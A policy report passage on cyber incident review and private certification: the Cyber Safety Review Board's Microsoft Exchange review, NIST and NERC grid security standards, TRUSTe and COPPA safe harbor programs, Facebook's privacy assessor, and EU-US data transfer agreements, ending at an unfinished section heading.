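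Storm-0558, a hacking group that investigators linked to the Chinese government, obtained a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and planned to retire in March 2021. Microsoft replaced the keys for its consumer accounts by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them at all after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active.

The key should have worked only on consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. However, Microsoft had started listing its consumer and business keys in one place, at customers' request, and had not properly updated the software that was supposed to tell them apart. As a result, Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations, accepted tokens signed with the stolen consumer key, and the hackers could open essentially any account on it.

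The intruders were selective. In May and June 2023, they entered the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The department's analysts had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that flagged unusual access to mailboxes. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium license. The Commerce Department had no such license, so when Microsoft told the department a week later that it was also a victim, it could start recording new activity but could not see most of what the hackers had already done.

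Cooperation during the emergency was mixed. The FBI told the board that Microsoft's help was critically important. But Microsoft, although already a member of the collaborative, put off contacting CISA because it did not yet know the cause, and it shared more only after CISA came to it with its own findings. Speaking early could have damaged Microsoft's reputation because the flaw in 2023 was its own, whereas the large companies responding to Log4j were dealing with somebody else's software and had good reason to speak up. Microsoft also had a respectable reason to wait, since early theories can be wrong. British investigators followed its early advice and spent two days collecting victims' phones and other hardware because they wrongly suspected that the hackers had stolen tokens from the devices.

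The board judged the intrusion preventable and called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". It based this partly on interviews with other cloud companies, which had protections that Microsoft lacked. It recommended that Microsoft's chief executive publish a plan with specific deadlines for security reforms, and that the company consider delaying new features until it had made substantial improvements. It also wanted all cloud companies to provide basic security logs at no extra charge.

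The board's questions led Microsoft to correct a public statement before the board had published anything. In September 2023 Microsoft announced that the hackers had probably found the key in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. Microsoft soon realized that it had no evidence of this and told the board so in November, but it corrected the statement only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked when it would. By then Microsoft had investigated 46 theories and still did not know how the hackers obtained the key.

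So a board without subpoena power exposed a false public statement by one of the world's largest companies. But Microsoft had unusually strong reasons to cooperate. The federal government is a major customer, federal officials were among the victims, and refusing would have looked very bad. A company with less to lose might have declined to answer, and the board could have done little about it.

Microsoft made several changes that matched the board's criticisms. In July 2023, before the review began, it agreed under government pressure to give more customers the security logs for free. That November it launched a company-wide security program, the Secure Future Initiative. After the board's April 2024 report, it expanded the program and tied part of senior executives' pay to security goals. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June that the company accepted responsibility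 for every problem the board had identified. By September the company reported that it was storing its signing keys in dedicated hardware and replacing them automatically, which addressed the weakness that had left the 2016 key in use.

It is hard to say how much of this the board caused, because Microsoft was already under pressure from the hack and from a separate Russian intrusion it disclosed in January 2024. The report probably had the most effect on the changes in management, because it shifted the blame from a single stolen key to years of decisions by executives. No outside body had a standing duty to check that Microsoft completed the reforms.

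### Competitors as judges

Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican who now chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, objected to how the board chose its members. He argued that companies, which deal with CISA all the time, might seek favor with its director to get a seat on the board and investigate their competitors. Neither Congress nor the public could see how the board decided who should withdraw from a case. MeriTalk's *Rep. Garbarino Wants More Transparent Cyber Safety Review Board* also reported his concern that companies would hesitate to give sensitive information to a board made up of their competitors.

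The concern is reasonable even if every member behaves honorably. DHS removed four members from the Microsoft case and cleared the other twelve. Dmitri Alperovitch, who signed the report as deputy chair, had co-founded CrowdStrike, a security company that competes with Microsoft, but left it in 2020. Nothing suggests that this affected the findings, and in *CSRB Report on Microsoft*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, the security expert Adam Shostack thought the board had given Microsoft the benefit of the doubt. But Microsoft's customers had to take the department's word that its ethics lawyers had removed the right members.

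Defenders of the mixed board reply that the people who understand cloud systems mostly work in the industry. CISA called the combination of government and private members "unique and valuable". This is a strong reason to involve industry experts, but a weaker one to let them vote on the conclusions. The recusal rules already removed people from the cases they were likely to know best, and the board filled the gap by interviewing 20 organizations, including Microsoft's competitors. In aviation, the NTSB lets aircraft makers help its investigators collect facts but excludes them when it decides what caused the crash.

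Leaving the work entirely to private firms would not solve the problem either. The Atlantic Council points out that firms investigating breaches have to consider their past and future clients, while the breached companies have to consider lawsuits and shareholders. Officials have conflicts too. CISA's director helped choose the board's cases and members, although CISA's own performance could be part of an investigation. In Senate testimony, Herr (2024) wanted the board to be independent of both government and industry conflicts.

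Britain brings in industry expertise through Industry 100, a scheme its National Cyber Security Centre has run since 2017. Companies lend the centre staff, usually part-time, and keep paying their salaries. The staff need security clearance and work alongside government analysts on tasks such as studying threats and drafting advice. This gives officials regular access to people who know how companies run their systems. The scheme carries a risk of capture because the staff still depend on their employers. But a conflict of interest does less damage in this work than it would on a panel that publicly assigns blame to competitors.

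### Dismissal and attempts at revival

On January 20, 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the review board. The acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, wrote that the department was "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that had penetrated major American telephone companies, and never published a report on it.

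The board was easy to stop because it rested on an executive order and a charter that the secretary could decline to renew. The NTSB exists under a law that only Congress can repeal. Troy Edgar, the department's deputy secretary, told senators in February 2025 that DHS would bring the board back "at the right time", Cybersecurity Dive reported. Four senators wrote to the department in May demanding that it do so at once.

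Two people who helped write the board's original rules have also proposed changes in Lawfare. They admitted that they should have set much clearer standards for which incidents deserve a review, and they wanted the support staff to keep working between investigations, for instance by tracking whether anyone had carried out the board's recommendations. Such tracking would have been useful in the Microsoft case, where the public had to rely mostly on the company's own progress reports.

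The latest plan for a replacement is a bill that Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced on November 18, 2026. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. The board could open an investigation only if a majority of its members voted for it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. The bill includes rules on conflicts of interest and access to information. The board could not regulate companies, punish them or decide who was legally liable. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill unless both chambers pass it by then.

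## Security standards written with industry: the NIST framework and the electric grid

The Cyber Safety Review Board could recommend better security but had no rules to enforce. American companies and officials have also written security standards together, some of which are mandatory. Any organization can choose whether to use the Cybersecurity Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, but a power company that ignores the electric grid's security standards risks a fine of more than $1 million a day.

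### A voluntary framework

Congress considered bills on the security of critical infrastructure in 2011 and 2012 but enacted none, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2013 Cybersecurity Executive Order* (2014). On February 12, 2013, President Obama instead signed Executive Order 13636, which directed NIST to build the framework from existing industry standards and best practices "to the fullest extent possible" (Federal Register, 2013). An executive order can't create new legal duties for private companies, so this one relied on voluntary cooperation and on powers that agencies already had.

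NIST held workshops around the country, released a draft in 2013 and published the first version of the framework in February 2014, Inside Cybersecurity reported. Companies were more likely to use practices they already knew, but a framework built from existing practice can't recommend much more than careful companies already do. NIST revised the framework in 2018 and again in February 2024, after two more years of comments and workshops. It was first written for critical infrastructure and is now meant for organizations of any kind.

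The framework lists results that an organization should achieve and lets the organization choose how to achieve them. It groups the results under six functions: Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond, Recover and, since 2024, Govern (Dark Reading, *NIST Releases Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*, 2024). A small water utility might start by listing its computers, then limit who can log in to them, watch for odd activity, plan its response to an attack, and practice restoring its systems from backups. Under Govern, its managers would decide who is responsible for this work and how much risk to accept.

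The utility can then write a profile, which compares the results it achieves now with the ones it wants, and plan its work to close the gap. The framework also has four tiers that describe how rigorously an organization manages risk. The framework has no pass mark, and NIST does not inspect or certify anyone.

Parts of the framework become binding when governments, customers or insurers adopt them. President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it in May 2017. Ohio passed a law in 2018 that gives companies a defense against some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programs reasonably conform to the framework or another listed standard. A hospital can write parts of the framework into a contract with a software supplier, which then breaks the contract if it neglects them. An insurer can ask about the same practices before it sells a policy, and a company that answers falsely may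 lose its coverage. Jones Day's *NIST Extends its Cybersecurity Framework to Cover Evolving Threats and Governance* (2024) says the latest revision has significant legal consequences because so many organizations use the framework to design and measure their security programs. A company with undemanding customers and no insurance, however, may face none of these obligations.

Evidence that organizations use the framework is easier to find than evidence that it prevents breaches. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* describes growing use by companies and government agencies around the world, but gives no figures. "Use" can also mean very little, since a company might borrow the six headings for a presentation and change nothing else. Even if adopters had fewer breaches, the framework might not be the reason, because careful companies are probably more likely to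 adopt it. A fair test would compare otherwise similar companies using honest breach data, which companies have good reasons to withhold.

### How the grid's rules became law

The electricity industry also started with voluntary rules. In 1968, three years after a huge blackout in the Northeast, it formed the council that became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The council wrote reliability criteria and relied on peer pressure to get companies to follow them. In 1997 an expert panel advising the council recommended mandatory standards, and a government task force agreed that a more competitive market would need them. A company in such a market can save money by cutting maintenance, but a failure on its lines may black out its neighbors.

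NERC modeled its new role on the securities industry's self-regulatory bodies, of which FINRA is now the best known. NERC drafted legislation with the support of the main trade groups, and several bills in Congress included the text, but none passed.

On August 14, 2003, a blackout cut power to more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada, at a cost of about $10 billion. Investigators found that companies had violated NERC's voluntary standards and that this had contributed directly to the blackout. Trees had touched power lines, operators lacked proper training, and their tools did not show them what was happening on the grid. Earlier blackouts had revealed the same problems.

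Congress responded with the Energy Policy Act of 2005. According to First and Faugust's *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (2025), the Act adopted NERC's draft almost word for word. Both are lawyers at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which supervises NERC, though they wrote in a personal capacity. The industry had asked for penalties against its own members and for a federal agency with the power to overrule its standards body, which eases the natural suspicion of capture when an industry drafts the law that governs it.

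The act let FERC certify one organization to write and enforce reliability standards, including cybersecurity standards, and FERC chose NERC in 2006. NERC is not a government agency. Under the U.S. Code, its rules must keep it independent of the companies it oversees while giving them fair representation.

### What FERC can order

| Matter | What FERC can do | What FERC cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| A standard that NERC proposes | Approve it or send it back | Edit the text |
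| A gap in the standards | Order NERC to submit a standard on a specific problem, and set a deadline | Dictate the wording, or insist on its own solution when NERC's works equally well |
| A violation | Confirm, change or cancel NERC's penalty, or impose one itself | Impose a penalty out of proportion to the violation |
| Reach of the standards | Approve rules for the high-voltage grid and the power plants it depends on | Regulate local distribution lines, or order companies to build new plants or lines |

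FERC rarely sends a standard back to NERC. First and Faugust count three such cases by May 2025, apart from a few disputes over interpretations and definitions. FERC usually approves a flawed standard and separately orders NERC to improve it, so companies must follow the first version while NERC works on the next. In 2008, FERC approved the first set of cybersecurity standards and ordered 106 changes to them. NERC counted 819 instructions from FERC about its standards between January 2007 and March 2016.

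Power companies complained that such detailed instructions amounted to FERC writing the standards itself. In 2010 they accused FERC of ignoring the act's requirement that it give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. FERC answered that NERC had to respond to an order but could decide how. It added that it had nothing to weigh if NERC did not explain its technical reasons.

The dispute was partly about voting. A proposed standard normally needs two-thirds approval in an industry ballot, and companies had used the ballot to stall a change FERC had ordered. FERC made NERC close this loophole. If the normal process fails to produce a standard that FERC has ordered, NERC's board can now return the draft with instructions, hold a technical conference and then a vote that needs only 60 percent, or have a compliant draft prepared directly.

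### One standard from order to audit

The grid's cybersecurity standards long focused on the boundary of a company's control network. An intruder who got past the boundary, perhaps with a supplier's password, could move from computer to computer, and the standards did not require the company to watch for such movement. In January 2023 FERC ordered NERC to write a standard for monitoring inside the network.

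NERC gives this kind of work to a team of industry experts who also have regular jobs. The team publishes drafts, collects comments and revises the text until it passes the ballot. NERC released its first draft on internal monitoring in December 2023, according to security vendor Industrial Defender's *FERC and NERC Strengthen CIP Standards*. It submitted the finished standard, CIP-015-1, to FERC on June 24, 2024. The standard requires companies to look for unusual activity inside their networks, keep data about what they find, and protect that data so that an intruder can't erase it.

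FERC found NERC's standard too narrow because it left out systems that check logins or control doors if they were outside the network's electronic boundary. An attacker who takes over a login system can enter the control network as a trusted user. NERC's omission was understandable, because FERC's order had used the term "CIP-networked environment" for the area to be monitored without defining it.

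Five trade associations supported the standard but opposed extending it to the outside systems. They warned of shortages of money, equipment and staff, and of so many false alarms that analysts would stop paying attention. They wanted NERC to study the threat first. NERC agreed with FERC on the extension. FERC approved the standard in *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025), defined the disputed term, and gave NERC 12 months from September 2, 2025 to submit a version that covers the outside systems.

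Six regional bodies do most of NERC's compliance checks. They audit companies, which also have to report their own violations. If an auditor finds that a company bound by CIP-015-1 has kept no monitoring data, the regional body assesses the risk this posed to the grid and usually negotiates a settlement, which may include a fine. NERC reviews the result and files it with FERC. The penalty can take effect on the 31st day after the filing, and either FERC or the company can start a review before then.

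Most penalties are small. In 2009 NERC filed 564 at once, for 140 companies, to clear a backlog of older and relatively minor violations. Of these, 541 required no payment, and the other 23 totaled $91,000. But Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout. The largest cybersecurity penalty that NERC has made public was $10 million, in January 2019, for 127 violations by one group of companies.

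FERC has reexamined the full facts of a NERC penalty only once, when it upheld a fine of $52,000. This record might mean that NERC's penalties are sound or that FERC is too easily satisfied. FERC informally looks through each month's filings, and companies have agreed to nearly all the penalties, so it has had few disputes to settle.

### Slow drafting, small sites and hidden names

NERC told FERC in 2007 that it could develop most standards within 12 months and complicated ones within 15. They took an average of 21.7 months. NERC and the industry partly blamed FERC, whose hundreds of instructions kept the same limited pool of experts busy.

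The worst delay was in setting a standard for cold weather. After a freeze disrupted the southwestern grid in 2011, NERC began work on one, then dropped it when one of its committees ranked extreme weather as a low priority. In February 2021 a winter storm forced grid operators in Texas and neighboring states to make the largest controlled power cuts in American history, and hundreds of people died. NERC submitted its first cold-weather standards that June. FERC shares responsibility for the delay because it could have ordered a standard at any point in those ten years.

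Defenders of slow drafting argue that the people who run the equipment can spot requirements that won't work. In 2024 a standard for solar, wind and battery plants failed several ballots because companies disagreed about exceptions for existing equipment that would be extremely expensive to upgrade. With FERC's deadline approaching, NERC's board used its special powers for the first time and called a technical conference. The revised draft passed the next ballot. The companies improved the standard, but the deadline and the threat of a board decision probably helped them agree.

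A second criticism is that the strictest rules don't cover smaller sites. CIP-015-1 applies to the control systems whose failure would do the most damage, and to medium-impact systems with certain outside connections. The trade associations argue that limited money and staff should go where the risk is highest. This makes sense if sites fail one at a time, but an attacker could hit many small sites together. FERC has already acted on the risk of many small sites failing together by accident. After a series of faults in which many smaller solar and wind plants disconnected from the grid at once, it made NERC bring such plants under its standards. FERC also told NERC to study whether internal monitoring should extend to the remaining sites, according to Inside Privacy's *FERC Orders Development of New Internal Network Security Monitoring Standards*.

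The public also can't find out which companies break the cybersecurity standards. NERC withheld the names in the $10 million case, and since September 2020 it has filed cybersecurity violations confidentially and stopped posting them. FERC and NERC fear that publishing a company's name with a description of its weaknesses would help attackers. That is a good reason for secrecy, though less so once the company has fixed the weaknesses. Customers can't tell whether their own utility neglects security, and outsiders can't judge whether NERC is too lenient. FERC has insisted on openness for other violations. In 2017 it refused to let NERC stop posting some minor violations that companies had found themselves, and in 2022 it rejected a plan that would have stopped FERC from seeing much of NERC's enforcement.

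### What enforcement changed

The best evidence that mandatory standards work comes from tree trimming, which had been inadequate before the 2003 blackout and helped cause it. Transmission companies must now keep trees away from their lines, and no contact with a tree has since set off a cascade of outages across the grid. The worst case, in 2007, cut off about 40,000 customers and spread to only one neighboring system. First and Faugust admit that luck may explain some of this. Two large blackouts, in 2008 and 2011, began with human error, and in both, operators again had poor information about what was happening on the grid.

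No comparable record exists for cyberattacks, so it is about as hard to prove that the grid's standards prevent them as it is to prove that NIST's framework does. But FERC can check whether a power company follows the rules, and NIST has no such power over the framework's users. FERC can also overrule the industry, as it did in June 2025 when it ordered wider monitoring despite reasonable objections from the trade associations. If NIST had recommended the same measure, the associations' members could have decided that it cost too much and ignored it.

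## Private certifiers in privacy: seals, children's data and transatlantic transfers

In online privacy, companies have mostly chosen and paid the firms that checked them, or certified their own compliance. Auditors of American power companies, by contrast, work under a federal commission that can overrule them. Private certification and self-certification can cover thousands of companies that no agency has the staff to examine, but they protect the public only if someone checks closely and companies that fail face consequences.

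### How a website earned a TRUSTe seal

In the late 1990s, shoppers had no easy way to know whether an unfamiliar website would sell their addresses. TRUSTe, which started as a California nonprofit in June 1997, offered a seal that trustworthy sites could display. According to *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009), TRUSTe's early corporate backers preferred private certification to the privacy rules that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was threatening to write. In 1999, the FTC endorsed private certifiers as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

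A website that wanted the seal described its own privacy practices, agreed to take part in TRUSTe's complaint process and paid up to $7,999 a year. TRUSTe then checked the site against its requirements. According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc*, TRUSTe used scanning software, interviews with the client, documents and manual tests. A visitor who clicked the seal reached a TRUSTe page confirming that it was genuine. TRUSTe also promised to review every site each year to catch changes such as a new owner or new tracking for advertisers.

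At first, TRUSTe required only that a site have a privacy policy, whatever the policy allowed. Some later rules repeated existing legal duties, such as letting people unsubscribe from emails. Edelman found that TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' self-descriptions and user complaints. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

### Were certified sites safer?

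A seal is useful only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

If this is true, certified sites will be trustworthy more often than uncertified ones. Edelman, then at Harvard Business School, tested this on about half a million popular websites, using a list from a large American internet provider. He measured trustworthiness with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose computers automatically visited sites, entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. They also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

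| Sites | Rated trustworthy | Rated untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

About 0.17 percent of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38 percent of the untrustworthy ones. Seeing the seal should therefore have made a shopper who knew these numbers slightly more suspicious. Edelman attributes the difference to adverse selection. If a seal is easy to get, the sites that most need to look honest have the strongest reason to buy it. The result held when he controlled for a site's popularity and type. It also held, but with a smaller effect, when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

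TRUSTe's members seem to have become less trustworthy as the program grew. None of its 28 certified sites in January 1998 were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 3.4 percent of its 1,554 sites in January 2006. This history is approximate, because Edelman judged the early members by how they behaved years later.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when Edelman first published them. It said that about 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification, and that every site it certified had to change something first. It also said that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes rated honest sites as untrustworthy. One of the four bad sites Edelman named, FunWebProducts, had never been certified and was on the public member list because of a database error.

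TRUSTe was right that the two systems measured different things. A site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules if its privacy policy disclosed this. But ordinary users probably read the seal as a general sign of honesty. Edelman also had a conflict of interest, which he disclosed, because he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Removing one wrongly listed site from the count would lower the share of untrustworthy members only from 5.4 to 5.3 percent. Edelman, an outsider using automated tests, had noticed problems that the paid certifier had missed. TRUSTe's reply confirmed that two of the four sites had since left the program, and a TRUSTe employee wrote below it that they were gone because Edelman had pointed them out.

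BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, was stricter. It investigated applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local bureau, which had its own rules. Its members look safer in the table, but with only three bad sites, the advantage was not statistically significant and does not show that the seal made a difference. The program was also slow and small. It issued only 631 certificates, while many more websites chose the less strict certifier, and it eventually closed to new applicants.

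### The FTC's case against TRUSTe

The FTC alleged that between 2006 and January 2013, TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised. TRUSTe became a for-profit company in July 2008 but kept recertifying clients whose privacy policies called it a nonprofit. Some of those policies were still wrong in the fall of 2013.

TRUSTe settled with the FTC in November 2014 and paid $200,000, less than $200 for each skipped review. According to the FTC, the settlement barred TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process and required it to keep more detailed records of its work on children's websites. Each later violation could cost it up to $16,000. Consumer groups, including the Center for Digital Democracy, challenged the proposed terms, but the FTC made the order final in March 2015 (FTC, 2015).

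The FTC could act because TRUSTe had made a false claim. Under the same law, it would have been much harder to punish a certifier that openly promised very little and kept that promise. It also took years for the FTC to bring the case. The websites that paid for the seals had little reason to complain about a missed inspection, and the shoppers who relied on the seals could not tell whether an inspection had taken place.

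### Approved programs for children's websites

Congress gave private certifiers a legal role in the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). The law generally requires websites and apps for children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's personal information. An industry group or company can ask the FTC to approve its own program, called a safe harbor program, for checking that these websites and apps comply.

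The FTC seeks public comment on the application and must decide within 180 days. The program's guidelines must protect children at least as well as the government's rule, according to the eCFR's *Safe harbor programs*. The program must review each member at least once a year and discipline those that break the guidelines. The FTC can revoke approval at any time if the program falls short.

Suppose a small studio makes a drawing app for six-year-olds. It pays an approved program to review how the app asks for parental consent, what it records about each child, and which outside companies receive the data. If the studio follows the program's guidelines, the law treats it as complying with most of the COPPA rule. If it violates the rule, the FTC must consider its history in the program before deciding whether to take action. One such program, kidSAFE, advertises that its certification helps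 shield members "from the threat of FTC fines and enforcement".

The toy company Hasbro benefited from this protection in 2016. New York's attorney general, who can also enforce COPPA, found illegal tracking on children's websites run by Hasbro and three other companies. Hasbro paid no penalty because it belonged to a safe harbor program, according to Winston & Strawn's *New York AG Concludes “Operation Child Tracker”* (2016). Yet Hasbro had not told the program about some of the tracking, so the program could not have reviewed it properly. There is a case for leniency toward a company that submits to regular reviews and makes an honest mistake, but that case is weaker when the company has not given the reviewer the facts.

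TRUSTe ran one of these programs too, with 32 customers, according to the law firm Hunton. Its software could find hidden trackers, but in many cases TRUSTe left most or all of a customer's children's pages out of the scan. When it did find a tracker, it accepted the customer's word that the tracker was legal. The New York attorney general announced a $100,000 penalty in 2017, in a statement that the Madison County Courier published as *Failures Left Visitors To Popular Children’s Websites Vulnerable To Illegal Tracking Technology*. TRUSTe also had to scan a substantial part of each children's site and judge the trackers for itself.

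### Aristotle's exit and the 2025 rule

The FTC approved Aristotle's safe harbor program in 2012. In early 2021 it warned the company that it might not be monitoring its members well enough. Aristotle's response did not satisfy the agency. FTC staff said they would recommend revoking the approval, and Aristotle withdrew on June 1. According to the FTC, it was the first program in two decades to leave the approved list under such pressure. Its members lost their special treatment. But an Aristotle representative said in MediaPost's *Aristotle Removed From COPPA 'Safe Harbor' Program* that the program had few clients, that the company was already winding it down, and that FTC staff had never suggested the company was deliberately ignoring the standards.

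Samuel Levine, who then led the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said there was a "clear conflict of interest" when website operators funded the organizations that policed them. Commenters on the FTC's 2025 rule revision had warned that programs gain from having more members and that some also sell consulting to the companies they review. The Entertainment Software Rating Board, which runs a program for game companies, denied that the conflict was inherent and pointed to the FTC's "robust" supervision. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) did not change who funds the programs, and it explains that the agency decided better reporting would be enough.

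Each program must now name its members in an annual report to the FTC, describe its business model, pass on the relevant consumer complaints it has received, and explain how it decides whom to discipline. Starting in 2028, it must report every three years on the technology it uses to check members. Its reviews must cover data security as well as privacy. kidSAFE objected that security reviews were beyond the programs' competence and would raise fees. The Better Business Bureau's program said it had been doing them for more than 20 years, so programs with the same government approval had apparently differed in what they reviewed.

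The programs must also publish lists of their members and of the particular products they have certified, so parents can now check a company's claim to belong. According to Public Knowledge (2024), the game company Miniclip claimed to belong to the Better Business Bureau's program until mid-2019, although its membership had ended in 2015. Parents had no official list to check at the time.

Parents still can't read the reviews. The FTC refused to require publication because reviews may contain business secrets, and because reviewers may hesitate to record faults if the public will read their findings. The annual report also doesn't have to mention a problem if the member corrects it quickly and the program decides not to discipline the member. This encourages companies to be candid with their reviewers, but the FTC may receive similarly clean reports from a program that rarely finds anything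 serious and one that finds many problems and gets them fixed.

The best argument for these programs is their reach. FTC staff estimate that about 6,140 operators fall under the children's rule, and that at least 94 percent of them are small businesses. The agency could never inspect them all every year. BBB National Programs' *Foghorn Whistle Blows* describes the arrangement as co-regulation that turns the law into practical advice for companies. A studio with five employees may well learn more from a reviewer than from the text of the rule. But the programs reach only the companies that join. TRUSTe's 32 customers would be about half a percent of the FTC's estimated total, and a company that knows it is breaking the law has little reason to volunteer.

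### Facebook's assessor

The FTC can also require a company that has already broken its promises to hire a private checker. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly sharing it. The resulting order, final in August 2012, required Facebook to run a privacy program and to hire an outside assessor every two years for 20 years. Facebook paid the assessor, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), and chose it subject to the FTC's approval.

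PwC found Facebook's privacy controls effective in successive reports, including one on the two years to February 2017. During those years, people outside Facebook improperly held the data of up to 87 million people. About 270,000 people had installed a personality quiz that a researcher, Aleksandr Kogan, offered through Facebook. Facebook's system at the time let such apps collect information about a user's friends as well, and Kogan passed the data to the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. Facebook learned of this from a newspaper report in December 2015, but most of the public heard about it only in March 2018.

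The way the assessments worked helps explain how PwC could miss this. Facebook's managers described the company's controls and asserted that they were effective, and PwC tested those controls. Such a test can show that a company follows its stated controls without showing that they are the right ones. Megan Gray, a privacy lawyer, argued in 2018 that these assessments should not be called audits, because they could rest heavily on the company's own claims. In PwC's defense, the FTC had not hired it to investigate thousands of outside developers, and Kogan had broken Facebook's rules by passing the data on. But the FTC received the reports and could have demanded a more thorough review.

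In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order. The assessor must now gather and test evidence itself and may not rely mainly on what managers say, and Facebook may not mislead the assessor. The assessor reports every quarter to a committee of independent directors. The FTC can remove an assessor as well as approve one. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must personally certify that the company is complying, and a false certification can bring civil or criminal penalties. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because they thought it did too little to change Facebook's business or hold its executives responsible.

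Facebook still pays the assessor. An experiment in India suggests this matters, because pollution auditors there reported more honestly when the factories they inspected no longer chose and paid them. Even so, the stricter instructions seem to have made a difference. In May 2023 the FTC said the new assessor had found significant gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program, and it proposed further restrictions on the company, by then called Meta, which contested them.

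### Certifying yourself for Europe

European law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. The United States has no general privacy law for companies, so in 2000 the European Commission and the US Commerce Department agreed on a workaround called Safe Harbor. The Commission would treat individual American companies as safe destinations if they promised to follow a set of privacy principles.

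Under Safe Harbor, a manufacturer in Ohio could receive the personnel files of its German employees if it published a privacy policy that followed the principles, named an independent body to handle complaints, and checked its own compliance or paid an outsider to do so. It also had to certify to the Commerce Department each year that it had met these requirements, and the department added the company to a public list. If the manufacturer broke its promise, the FTC could sue it for deception.

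In 2008 the Australian consulting firm Galexia examined the Commerce Department's list of Safe Harbor members. It had 1,597 entries, but 1,109 remained after Galexia removed duplicates and companies that had left or let their membership lapse. Only 348 of those, or 31 percent, met even the basic requirements for handling complaints. Another 206 companies falsely claimed on their websites to be members. Galexia mostly read what companies had published, so its count does not measure how they treated people's data. But anyone with a web browser could have found these faults, and the Commerce Department had not corrected them. The FTC brought its first Safe Harbor case in 2009, nine years after the program began.

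Hiring an outside certifier was not necessarily better. TRUSTe had sold a Safe Harbor seal since 2002, and its promise of annual reviews covered that seal too, according to the FTC.

Safe Harbor did have a legal benefit. By the time it ended, more than 4,000 American companies had made public promises about European data, and the FTC could enforce those promises. Without the program, many of those companies would have owed Europeans no such duty under American law. The FTC also brought many more cases in the later years, including one against Cambridge Analytica, which had kept claiming to belong to Safe Harbor's successor after its certification lapsed in 2018.

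### Why the court struck down two agreements

Safe Harbor fell mainly because of US government surveillance, rather than the companies' poor compliance. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist, challenged the transfer of his Facebook data after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013. In October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Commission's decision that Safe Harbor was adequate. The principles bound companies but not the US government, which could override them for national security, and Europeans had no effective way to challenge the surveillance in court. The judges accepted that self-certification could be reliable if somebody effectively detected and punished violations.

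Privacy Shield replaced Safe Harbor in 2016. It kept self-certification, gave the Commerce Department more checking to do, and created an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle complaints about surveillance. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in July 2020. The court found that American law still allowed more surveillance than was strictly necessary and that the ombudsperson could not issue binding orders to the intelligence agencies. The ruling ended Privacy Shield's legal protection for every participating company, regardless of how honest the company was or how good its auditor was.

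The third agreement, the Data Privacy Framework, took effect in July 2023. Companies still certify themselves every year, and the main changes apply to the government. President Biden ordered intelligence agencies to limit surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate, and created a Data Protection Review Court whose decisions bind the agencies. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the agreement, arguing that the new review court was not independent and that the United States still collected data in bulk without prior approval.

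The General Court dismissed Latombe's case on September 3, 2025. It assessed the American safeguards as they stood when the Commission approved the agreement in 2023, so it did not rule on later events. In January 2025, for example, President Trump removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left that surveillance watchdog without enough members to do much of its work. Latombe appealed in October 2025 to the Court of Justice, which had struck down both earlier agreements.

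## Negotiated privacy codes in the United States and Europe

In the 2010s, the Obama administration wanted companies and consumer groups to negotiate some of the rules that certifiers check against. *Going Dutch?* (Hirsch, 2013) describes the administration's 2012 plan, in which Congress would pass a broad privacy law and negotiated codes of conduct would spell out what it meant for particular industries. Companies that followed an FTC-approved code would get a safe harbor like the one for children's websites. Congress never passed the law, but the Commerce Department held the talks anyway. The Netherlands had combined a privacy law with industry codes since 1989, so the two countries offer a rough comparison of bargaining with and without a law behind it.

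### The facial recognition talks

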